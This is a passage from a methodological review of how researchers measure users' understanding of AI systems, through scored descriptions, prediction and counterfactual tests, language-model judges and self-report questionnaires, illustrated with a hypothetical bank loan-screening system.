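The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, that it tries to maximise its score, that it attacks enemies rather than friends, and that it prefers large, healthy targets. They added small bonuses for subtler observations and deducted points for misconceptions, such as 15 for believing that the agent tries to protect itself. Two researchers coded 20 per cent of the descriptions with 90.2 per cent agreement, and one coded the rest. The comparison between groups changed little when the team tried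 several sets of weights for the bonuses and deductions.

People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did significantly better than people who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

The descriptions also showed who had noticed a kind of bug in the agent, which a total score would hide. The agent predicted that it would damage its own side even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned this during training, when it sometimes made random moves and hit friendly targets. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed, and all eight had seen reward bars.

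The reference account is the weakest part of the scoring, because the four main ideas describe what the designers wanted the agent to do. At one decision point, a participant correctly predicted which enemy the agent would target, explaining that this enemy had the lowest health. Yet under the rubric, participants earned 12.5 points for saying that the agent generally prefers healthier enemies and lost five for saying that it goes after weak ones. That preference may be real, with exceptions, but a count of the agent's actual choices would have been a firmer basis for marking people wrong.

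Good descriptions did not reliably accompany good predictions either. At three of the 14 decision points, the group given both explanations made the worst predictions and the group given none made the best. Some participants given both explanations said the amount of information confused them. They may have understood the agent's general approach but been unable to apply it to a particular map in the time they had.

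### What an account can miss

Hoffman and colleagues accept that people may be unable to describe their whole mental model, or describe it well, but think that people can explain how they understand a system if they have enough guidance. The code "missing" is therefore ambiguous. Paul didn't mention the payslip because he had never thought about it, but Ines may have left out debt payments because she thinks they don't matter or because she assumed the researcher already knew about them.

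A follow-up question would settle this, but it might also change Paul's understanding. If the researcher asks which income figure the system uses, Paul may look at the application form, see the payslip and only then work out the problem with seasonal workers. The researcher would then record a belief that Paul didn't have before the interview. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that people understand something better after explaining it, which is useful in teaching but makes it harder to measure what they understood beforehand.

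Similarly, in Kulesza and colleagues' study, a participant who had already read the list of the system's inputs several times asked whether the computer took lyrics into account. When the researcher refused to answer, the participant read the list again and decided that the computer probably didn't. If the researcher hadn't asked her to explain each song, she might have gone on believing that it did.

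It helps to ask open questions first and specific ones later. Comparing groups is also safer than relying on individual scores, provided that everyone answers the same questions. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, only the groups with explanations had to say at each decision point which saliency map or reward bar was most important and why. Some of the benefit credited to the explanations may therefore have come from the extra questions. Even when the questions are identical, answering them may give all the groups better mental models than ordinary users, who aren't questioned after every decision. To measure that effect, the bank could question a random half of its officers during their first month with the system and give all of them the same interview at the end.

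Accounts may also favour people who express themselves well. Anderson and colleagues had trouble with vague phrases such as "biggest threat", which could refer to something on the map or to a gut feeling. A participant who expressed the same belief more clearly would have been easier to credit. Neither they nor Kulesza and colleagues report a measure of verbal skill, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

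The closest evidence concerns gaming experience. Among participants who saw no explanations, experienced gamers tended to write better descriptions of the agent (a correlation of 0.44) but were hardly better at predicting its actions (0.09). Perhaps they had the vocabulary to describe a strategy, or guessed from other games what goals a sensible agent would have. This evidence is weak at best, because in the group that saw both explanations, gamers' descriptions were if anything slightly worse.

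### Choosing rules from a list

Participants need less verbal skill if they can build their account from ready-made parts. In *How to Answer Why*, Schrills and Franke (2020) propose a procedure in which people look at patient profiles alongside a mock-up AI's diagnoses. The researchers write the AI's rules, so they have an exact account to compare participants' answers with and can include flaws on purpose. After a set number of cases, participants reconstruct the rules by choosing from lists. They pick a condition that makes a rule apply, such as high blood glucose, then a second condition that must also hold, such as fatigue, and say whether the combination makes a diagnosis of diabetes more or less likely.

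With a diagram, a researcher can count the correct elements, missing elements and correct relations without interpreting prose. Schrills and Franke distinguish three ways a mental model can go wrong: it can lack a relevant element, include an irrelevant one, or connect the elements incorrectly. They point out that researchers cannot tell from the number of correct predictions which of these has happened.

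In the bank example, the procedure would quickly pick up Ines's belief that income below 3,000 leads to rejection. Paul would have more trouble, because Schrills and Franke limit the lists to information that participants can see in the profile, and no ratio appears on an application form. He could choose "income below 2,500" and "debt payments above 1,000", but these only roughly express what he knows. Adding the ratio to the list would solve his problem but give Ines a strong hint. The paper reports no participants, so we don't yet know whether people can use the procedure well.

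### Language models as coders

Another approach is to let people speak freely and have a language model code the transcripts. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to turn 50 think-aloud transcripts into graphs of people's reasoning. At that pace, all 4,947 transcripts would have taken 816 hours. The researchers also had seven language models produce graphs, and every model's graphs matched the human coders' significantly less than the human coders' matched each other's. The researchers still judged the models' graphs informative if read with caution.

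In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), human researchers marked 428 relevant passages in interviews with 20 people. Unmodified GPT-4o found 238 of them, and a version with an added knowledge base found only 124. Together the two versions missed 190, so the second found none of the passages that the first had missed.

In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), a study of interviews with survivors of firearm violence, the language models produced too many codes. Human coders wrote 41 initial codes for 21 interviews and reduced them to 11, while the models generated an average of 3,072. The best runs covered all 11 human codes, but coverage was also higher when the text was divided in a way that could yield as many as 16,000 codes, so coverage alone is weak evidence of good coding.

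None of these studies examined people's beliefs about an AI system. Deciding whether Ines's remark matches one of six fixed propositions may be easier than finding themes in an open interview, and newer models may do better than the ones these teams used. A research team could check this on its own data without much work. Two people would code a fifth of the accounts, as Anderson and colleagues did, and the team would use the model for the rest only if its codes matched each person's about as closely as the two people's codes matched each other.

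### Accounts that nobody scores

Many researchers collect users' accounts without marking them as right or wrong, so their findings show which ideas users hold but not whether those ideas are accurate. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), researchers interviewed early users of tools in which several AI agents share a task. They drew a map of each person's ideas and grouped the ideas into themes, such as seeing the agents as a team of specialists. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), one researcher interviewed 14 scientists, partly about how they thought code-writing models worked, and coded the transcripts alone.

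Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, elicited mental models for another purpose, to design explanations. They tried their approach, MIND-X, on fake product reviews. Ten people, all with university degrees, thought aloud while they judged genuine and fake reviews. Two researchers coded the transcripts to identify the cues they relied on, such as emotional tone and the reviewer's credibility. The study therefore captured people's beliefs about reviews, not about an AI system that detects fake ones.

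The team then wrote the cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified reviews and used the cues to explain its verdicts. In the evaluation, 166 people compared these explanations with a more traditional kind, which highlighted the words that most influenced a different classifier. In their ratings, the written explanations had advantages on five of six measures: ease of understanding, satisfaction, trustworthiness, persuasiveness and helpfulness for deciding. The sixth measure was mental demand.

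None of the rating questions tested participants' knowledge of the classifier, so the results concern perceived understanding. Participants also had little chance to learn where ChatGPT fails, because it had classified every review in the evaluation correctly. This was consistent with the aims of Naveed and colleagues, who did not set out to reproduce the classifier's own logic and who argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of an output.

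Explanations designed around people's existing beliefs risk confirming those beliefs whether or not they are true. If the bank took this approach, it would interview Ines, learn that she thinks about applicants in terms of income, and tell her that the system rejected applicant A because of a low income. She would probably find that easy to understand, and she would go on believing in the 3,000 limit.

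## Experiments that ask users to predict the system

When Ines left debt payments out of her account of the screening system, the researcher could not tell whether she thought they were irrelevant or had just not mentioned them. In a prediction test, the researcher shows her an application and asks what the system will do with it. Ines doesn't have to put her beliefs into words, and the researcher can check her answer against the system's output. Choosing the applications is the hard part, because people can score well on a badly chosen set while knowing very little about the system.

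### Scoring the predictions

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the user's prediction equals the system's output:

accuracy = matching predictions ÷ all predictions

Accuracy is hard to interpret when one output is much more common than the other. Suppose the system passes 80 of 100 test applications and rejects 20. An officer who always predicts "pass" scores 80 per cent. A second officer who correctly predicts 72 of the passes and 14 of the rejections scores 86 per cent.

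| | System passes | System rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second officer predicts pass | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Second officer predicts reject | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that would occur by chance, given how often the officer and the system each give each answer:

kappa = (accuracy − expected accuracy) ÷ (1 − expected accuracy)

For the second officer, the expected accuracy is 0.78 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.20 = 0.668, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.668) ÷ (1 − 0.668), or about 0.58. For the officer who always answers "pass", the expected accuracy is 0.80, equal to the actual accuracy, so kappa is 0. Their accuracies differ by only six points, but the officer who always answers "pass" has shown no ability to tell the system's passes from its rejections.

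A researcher could instead use equal numbers of passes and rejections, so that a constant answer scores only 50 per cent. This still wouldn't detect an officer who ignores the system and works out which applicants deserve a loan. If she and the system are both usually right, her predictions will usually match its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, solved this problem by testing people on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so that anyone who always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent.

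### Keeping the answer out of the test

Most explanations contain the output they explain. If a participant reads "rejected because debt payments are 50 per cent of income" next to the application whose outcome they are supposed to predict, they can answer correctly by copying the first word. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that showed people explanations of the same items they were tested on. They also point out that LIME, a popular method that approximates a complex model around one input with a simple weighted sum, shows users a predicted probability, which nearly reveals the output.

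One remedy is to explain some applications and test people on others. Another is a counterfactual prediction test, in which users see an input, the system's output and perhaps an explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure for language models, in which the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the edited question, and predicts the new answer first without the explanation and then with it.

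Even then, an explanation can reveal an answer. If the bank tells officers that applicant A would have passed with debt payments of 800 or less, they can predict what happens at 700 without knowing anything else about the system. A researcher comparing several types of explanation should pick edits that none of the explanations describes.

### Measuring what the explanation added

A good score doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the user might have scored just as well without it. Testing people before and after they see explanations is better, but people also improve with practice. A control group can go through the same steps without the explanations. The effect is then the gain in the group that saw explanations minus the gain in the control group:

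effect = (after − before, with explanations) − (after − before, control)

Suppose officers who see explanations improve from 62 to 74 per cent, while officers who only look at the same past applications again improve from 61 to 68. The effect of the explanations is 12 − 7, or 5 percentage points. Without the control group, the whole 12-point improvement would have appeared to come from the explanations.

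### Two beliefs with the same score

Ines and Paul were both right about applicants A and D, but for different reasons. A longer test can have the same problem. Suppose a researcher draws 20 applications from the files at their branch. By chance, the eight applicants who earn less than 3,000 are also the ones with ratios above 40 per cent. The other twelve earn more and have ratios of 40 per cent or less. Ines predicts from income and Paul from the ratio, and both get 20 out of 20.

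One counterfactual question would show the difference between Paul's and Ines's understanding of the system. Applicant A earns 2,000 a month and pays 1,000 a month on debts, and the system rejects A. The researcher asks what the system would do if the debt payments were 500. Debt payments would then be 25 per cent of income, and the system would pass A, as Paul predicts. Ines thinks only income matters, so she predicts another rejection.

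But an edit distinguishes the two beliefs only if they lead to different predictions. If the researcher raises A's income to 3,200 and leaves the debts alone, the ratio falls to about 31 per cent and both officers predict a pass, for different reasons. Drawing more applications from the files might not help much either. If the two beliefs led to different predictions for one application in 20, Ines would average 95 per cent and Paul 100, and in a short test the researcher could easily mistake the difference for a slip. To write good counterfactual items, a researcher needs some idea of which beliefs people hold, which is a reason to interview a few users first.

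### Five explanation methods

Hase and Bansal used both kinds of test on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two kinds of neural network. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, there were four kinds of explanation:

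- Anchor gives a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output is very likely to stay the same.
- The prototype method shows the most similar known example and the features that make it similar.
- The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that ends in a different output.
- The composite combines the other four methods.

In the ordinary prediction test, participants studied 16 examples with their outputs and then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw inputs with their outputs and predicted the outputs for edited versions of those inputs, before and after reading explanations of the original outputs. Half of the edits left the output unchanged.

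Before seeing explanations, participants averaged 63 per cent on film reviews and 71 per cent on personal records. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost afterwards. It groups the same 2,166 responses once by subject and once by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Personal records | Prediction test | Counterfactual prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
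| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's on personal records (p = 0.014) and the prototype method's on the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) are statistically significant. Even those may be due to chance, because with 20 comparisons and a threshold of 0.05, about one would be significant on average if none of the methods worked. But the margins of error are about 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points.

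Hase and Bansal's design cannot separate the effect of explanations from the effect of practice. They attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations, on the grounds that nothing else changed, but participants also had a second look at the examples and a second attempt at the same questions. Subtracting the effect of practice would require a control group that did the same without seeing explanations.

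One explanation failed on a review that called a film "bittersweet". Anchor gave that word alone as the condition for the positive output, but the edited review said "teary" instead, and its output was negative. The rule might have been accurate, but it covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help participants predict the new output. Only 7 of the 13 responses to this item were correct after explanations. The edited text also contained a strange phrase about "devoid events", and Hase and Bansal accept that many of their edited reviews were unlike anything a reviewer would write.

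Two other experiments found no improvement in prediction. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) tested explanations for a system that recognises activities in videos. More truthful explanations helped people do their task, but the study found no evidence that explanations helped them predict the system's answers. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 people guessed how text classifiers would label reviews and then edited the reviews to make the classifiers less confident. None of the explanations improved the guesses, although some helped with the editing.

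This suggests that a prediction test can miss partial knowledge. An officer might learn from explanations that lower debt payments help an applicant, but not where the limit is. She could then give an applicant sound advice about what to change and still mispredict the system's decisions on applicants near the limit.

### Predicting a price and noticing a mistake

When a system's output is a number, few predictions will match it exactly, so researchers usually measure how far off they are. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used the absolute difference between a model's output and the participant's prediction of it. If the model prices a flat at $1.2 million and the participant predicted $1 million, the error is $200,000.

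*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants saw descriptions of New York flats and a model's estimates of their prices. The model used either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Some participants could see how much each feature added to the price, while for others the model was a black box. On ordinary flats, all the versions gave the same rounded price, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

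In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see how the two-feature model worked predicted its prices most accurately (p < 0.001). Those who could see how the eight-feature model worked were the least accurate, behind even the black-box groups. So showing people how a model works helped only when it had few features. The two-feature group also had the formula in front of them, so some of their success may have come from doing the arithmetic.

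The last flat in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't factor in the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a false belief about the model may have helped people in the black-box groups estimate the flat's real value more accurately. These participants seem to have assumed that the model would account for how odd three bathrooms are in a one-bedroom flat, as they did, and they predicted a lower price than it gave. Having written down a low figure, they may have stayed close to it when they made their own estimate.

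The prediction task may therefore have influenced the result. In the third experiment, people estimated every flat's value before they had heard of the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The fourth experiment left out the prediction task, and people who saw the formula again corrected the mistake less. But the groups did not differ significantly when a message pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. It is more likely that people busy with the formula failed to notice the odd flat, since anchoring on their own predictions can't fully explain these results.

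In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who had seen the two-feature formula also gave their own estimates for new flats that were closer to the model's, before they saw the model's prices. They had apparently started to value flats the way the model did. When a user's opinions and the system's outputs agree, it is difficult to tell whether she is predicting the system or giving her own view.

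### Counting near misses

A game-playing agent may have dozens of possible moves, so scoring users' guesses only as right or wrong loses information about how wrong each guess was. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports one decision in a game for which nobody in one group picked the agent's exact square and the other groups made about one correct guess each, so right-or-wrong scoring could hardly distinguish the groups.

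Koujalgi and colleagues proposed several finer measures, including loss in value:

loss in value = agent's value for its own move − agent's value for the predicted move

At one decision, the agent assigned its best square a value of 0.2118 and the next best 0.2009, so a participant who chose the second square would lose only 0.0109. At the next decision the two values were 0.2438 and 0.2011, and the same mistake would lose 0.0427, almost four times as much. When two moves have the same value, a participant loses nothing by choosing one over the other.

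*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to 69 people with no background in AI, who made 17 predictions about an agent playing a larger version of noughts and crosses. The designers' original explanations were shown to 34 of the people, and the other 35 saw a version revised to suit people with different ways of solving problems. The two groups differed on one of the 17 predictions when answers were scored as right or wrong, and on six when they were scored by loss in value. These differences were visible in the charts and are not results of significance tests.

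The six predictions revealed a flaw in the revised version, which included a popular list of the five moves the agent had rated highest on its previous turn. For three of the predictions, the game had changed little since that turn, so a move from the list was usually a good guess. For the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people who had the list wrongly chose moves from it significantly more often than people who had never seen it. They had used the list as a source of answers, with little idea why the agent rated those moves highly.

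*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), the main report of this experiment, reports that people who saw the revised version wrote better descriptions of the agent's behavior. Their predictions were no better than the other group's and may have been worse. Anderson and colleagues found a similar mismatch with their tank game. In both cases, which explanation looked better would have depended on the measure used.

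A participant who is good at the game will tend to have a small loss in value even if she has no particular beliefs about the agent, because she will choose mostly strong moves and a strong agent will value those moves highly. A researcher could check for this by including positions where the agent plays badly, much as Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs.

### Predicting where a language model will be right

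People use language models for so many tasks that they have to guess from a few answers what else a model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* The guesses are about where a model makes mistakes (its error boundary) more than about its exact output. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

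Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate. To find pairs that would, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the judgements they had collected so far and used it to choose most of the later pairs. BERT predicted people's revisions fairly well. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT's predicted probability that an answer would change people's estimates was 0.46 for wrong answers and 0.32 for right ones.

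Vafa and colleagues then checked whether these expectations suited eight real models. They scored each expectation as

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where b is the person's estimated probability that the model is right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. They divided the total by the highest score possible. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident about two questions and the model gets one of them right. With α at 1, the score is (0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 2, or 0.5. With α at 99, which represents a user who won't rely on the model unless she is 99 per cent sure, it is (0.8 + 99 × 0.2) ÷ 100, or about 0.21. Her misplaced confidence now counts for almost everything.

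GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models (0.569) with equal weights, but the lowest (0.379) with α at 99, where the much weaker Alpaca had the highest (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences, because its successes make people too confident that it will answer other questions correctly.

The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. At that weight, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, which puts their confidence at about 62 per cent in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61 per cent in Alpaca's. These are BERT's estimates of what people would believe, rather than judgements people made about those models. All eight models are now out of date, so the lasting contribution is the method and the finding that people generalise in regular ways.

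### Finding the steps that matter

Many newer language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and readers may take it as a description of how the model reached the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps depend on which. They used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 simple maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one.

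Eighty people with university degrees answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, only one of which would change the target if removed. Participants also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. They picked the right sentence 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 per cent. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40 per cent of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42).

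One question shows why this was so hard. The problem is about James, who runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but the correct choice is a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model can presumably still find the distance in the problem, but it writes a different kind of sentence next.

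Participants therefore mispredicted what the model would write, but they may still have understood which facts support which. The test covers only the next sentence, and changing that sentence may not affect the final answer. It does show that people can't work out a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning as they would read a person's. They scored 21 per cent on Qwen-3's texts, worse than guessing, so their intuitions led them away from the right sentence. They scored 38 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's, but there were so few questions for each model that the difference may partly reflect which sentences happened to come up.

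### Explanations that models give of themselves

Language models can also explain their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 people a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and an edited version of the question, which might ask whether *some* birds fly instead of whether *all* birds fly. The participants predicted GPT-4's answer to the edited question, first without seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then after seeing it.

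Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the gain in accuracy as modest and uneven, but also conclude that self-explanations help people anticipate a model. That conclusion seems too generous, because a two-point gain is small enough to be due to chance or practice, and no control group made a second prediction without an explanation.

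How the researchers edited the questions affected accuracy much more than the explanations did. Before seeing any explanation, people were right about 82 per cent of the questions that changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 36 per cent of those that reversed an assumption in the original, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Two studies of the same explanations could report very different accuracies just because they used different kinds of edits.

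Participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a general criterion that also applied to the edited question, but could mislead when it offered a plausible detail that had no bearing on the new answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

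### Language models in place of people

Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model make the predictions instead. Hong and Roth used both people and models, so the results can be compared. Explanations improved average accuracy by about 15 points for their stronger model judge and about 31 for the weaker one, but by only 2 points for people. Some of this difference may arise because the judges guessed less often without an explanation. But on the questions that people had answered, the judge gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the human only about 60 per cent of the time. A study that used only model judges would have reported a large benefit from explanations, even though they barely helped people.

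Results from model judges also vary. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers improved other models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 points and, for the best-performing models, corrected about a third of the errors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which looks at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, found that ordinary self-explanations helped none of five predictor models. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

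Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that model judges may hardly use the explanations. The judges predicted how a classifier would label texts, half of which it had labelled wrongly. On several sets of texts, a judge that saw only the task and the label names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70 per cent. Giving the true label every time would have scored 50 per cent. To reach 70, the judge must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts were hard for both.

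Explanations added little to this. For one classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one explanation method described "dentist" with words about dentistry and teeth, while another described the same profession with words about professors and PhDs. Average scores were identical with both methods. Telling the judge to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

Replacing the label names with neutral ones such as "Class 1" stops a judge from answering from general knowledge alone, but it also lets an explanation score well just by revealing what "Class 1" stands for. Poché and colleagues created a dummy explanation that revealed only the labels' meanings and nothing about how the classifier worked. It beat every real method they tested. They recommend always including such a dummy, using several judges, testing on more of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that a judge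 can't solve from general knowledge. Their judges were fairly small models without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently.

With those precautions, if model judges predict the system better after reading an explanation, that is evidence that the explanation contains usable information about the system. Such results could help a research team decide which of 20 explanation designs to test on people. They can't show that people would find, understand or remember the information, since a model judge doesn't start with a human user's beliefs. A language model given applicant A's form would probably predict a rejection without any explanation, because heavy debts are a common reason to refuse a loan. The bank would learn very little from the model's score about whether an explanation could change Ines's mind about the 3,000 limit.

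## Questionnaires and the gap between perceived and tested understanding

A quicker way to study Ines's understanding of the screening system is to ask her how well she understands it. A questionnaire takes a few minutes, needs no reference account, and produces a rating that the bank can average across hundreds of officers. The rating measures perceived understanding, which was a poor guide to what people knew in studies that also tested them, though some ratings were more accurate than others.

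### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers can choose between questionnaires about the explanation, trust in the system, and how predictable the system seems. Hoffman and colleagues wrote the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and reproduced items from several older trust questionnaires. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a scale of the same name.

| Questionnaire | Sample items | What it captures |
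|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale (8 items) | The explanation "has sufficient detail"; it "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system | Feeling that the explanation gave understanding |
| Cahour and Forzy's trust scale (4 items) | "Are the actions of the [tool] predictable?" | Trust, with perceived predictability as one part |
| Adams and colleagues' trust scale (6 items) | "Can you understand how it works?"; "Do you like using it?" | Trust, with perceived understanding as one part |
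| Perceived System Predictability scale (6 items) | "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." | Feeling able to predict the system |

Hoffman and colleagues checked the satisfaction scale in two ways. In one, 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers judged whether each of nine draft items was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful or unnecessary. Many people found an item about irrelevant details confusing, and the team dropped it and kept the other eight. Agreement that the items belonged, measured on an index from −1 to 1, averaged between 0.43 and 0.60 depending on the group of attendees. The recommended minimum is 0.50.

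Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and directions on a phone. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference is large, but with so few raters it narrowly missed statistical significance. The published scale has eight items worth up to five points each, for a maximum of 40, so either the raters used a different version or the 42.75 is a misprint.

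The bad explanations were thin, included irrelevant details and were wrong in places. A driver may notice that an explanation of cruise control is wrong, but an officer reading a false explanation of the screening system usually has nothing to compare it with. Neither check measured what people knew after reading the explanations. The checks support using the scale to measure satisfaction, but they don't show that satisfied users have accurate beliefs.

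Understanding is only one part of what a trust questionnaire measures. An officer could score high on Adams and colleagues' scale because she likes the system and finds it useful, even if she gives a low rating to the item on how the system works. Reporting that item separately would help, but Schuff and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell how well a single item reflects the underlying feeling unless they have compared it with other items on the same subject.

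Researchers usually make that comparison with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. Values above 0.7 are usually considered acceptable. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, gave two questionnaires to ten novices and ten machine-learning experts who had tried three kinds of explanation. Alpha was 0.74 for the Explanation Satisfaction Scale but only 0.60 for four parts of a questionnaire called Trust in Automation, including the part on predictability. Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved perceived predictability, but everyone saw explanations, so the study had no comparison group without them.

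Perceived System Predictability has had more development than the other scales described here. Schuff and colleagues started with 60 items and cut them down with the help of six experts and written interviews with 25 crowd workers. They then showed 200 other people examples of a fictional system sorting coloured shapes into two classes. The system had five versions, which differed in how many examples people saw and how consistently it behaved. Differences between the versions accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, but the scale could not reliably separate four of the ten pairs of versions.

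The six items cover three kinds of predictability: whether users have seen enough of the system, whether it behaves consistently, and whether they can tell what it will do. The three parts correlated at about 0.88 to 0.90, and alpha was 0.96, so people answered the six items almost as if they were one question. The parts could differ in principle, since a user who had seen thousands of decisions by an erratic system could score high on the first and low on the second. Scores also correlated at 0.86 with an older questionnaire on how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems, so people who feel able to predict a system also tend to feel that they understand it.

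### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often lower such ratings once they have to explain what they know, which is one reason to doubt them. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how their participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.

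For four of the items, participants wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They reported less understanding after writing their explanations than before. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four likely causes of this gap. People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. They confuse being able to name a system's parts with knowing how the parts work together. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, and they rarely practise giving one. The second cause could easily affect the bank's officers, who see the same application form fields every day and may mistake that familiarity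 for knowledge of how the system uses them.

The wording of a questionnaire can also be ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. Ines might likewise agree that she understands how the screening system works because she knows how to submit an application and read the result. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know something because they could easily get it from a search engine or an AI. An officer with an explanation open on her screen might make the same mistake.

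### Ratings before and after a test

Chromik and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to an AI system much like the bank's. Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform, where a model used seven facts about each applicant to predict the risk of default. They saw 16 applications at a time in a table. Red cells marked facts that raised the predicted risk and blue cells those that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. The values behind the colours came from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the input features.

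Forty people recruited through a university took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part on their own. Both groups rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant they could name the facts the model used, 4 meant they knew which facts mattered more, and 7 meant they knew how much each value mattered and how the values interacted. The crowd workers gave an extra rating at the start, after looking at predictions without explanations.

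| Rating given after | Moderated group (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions alone | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

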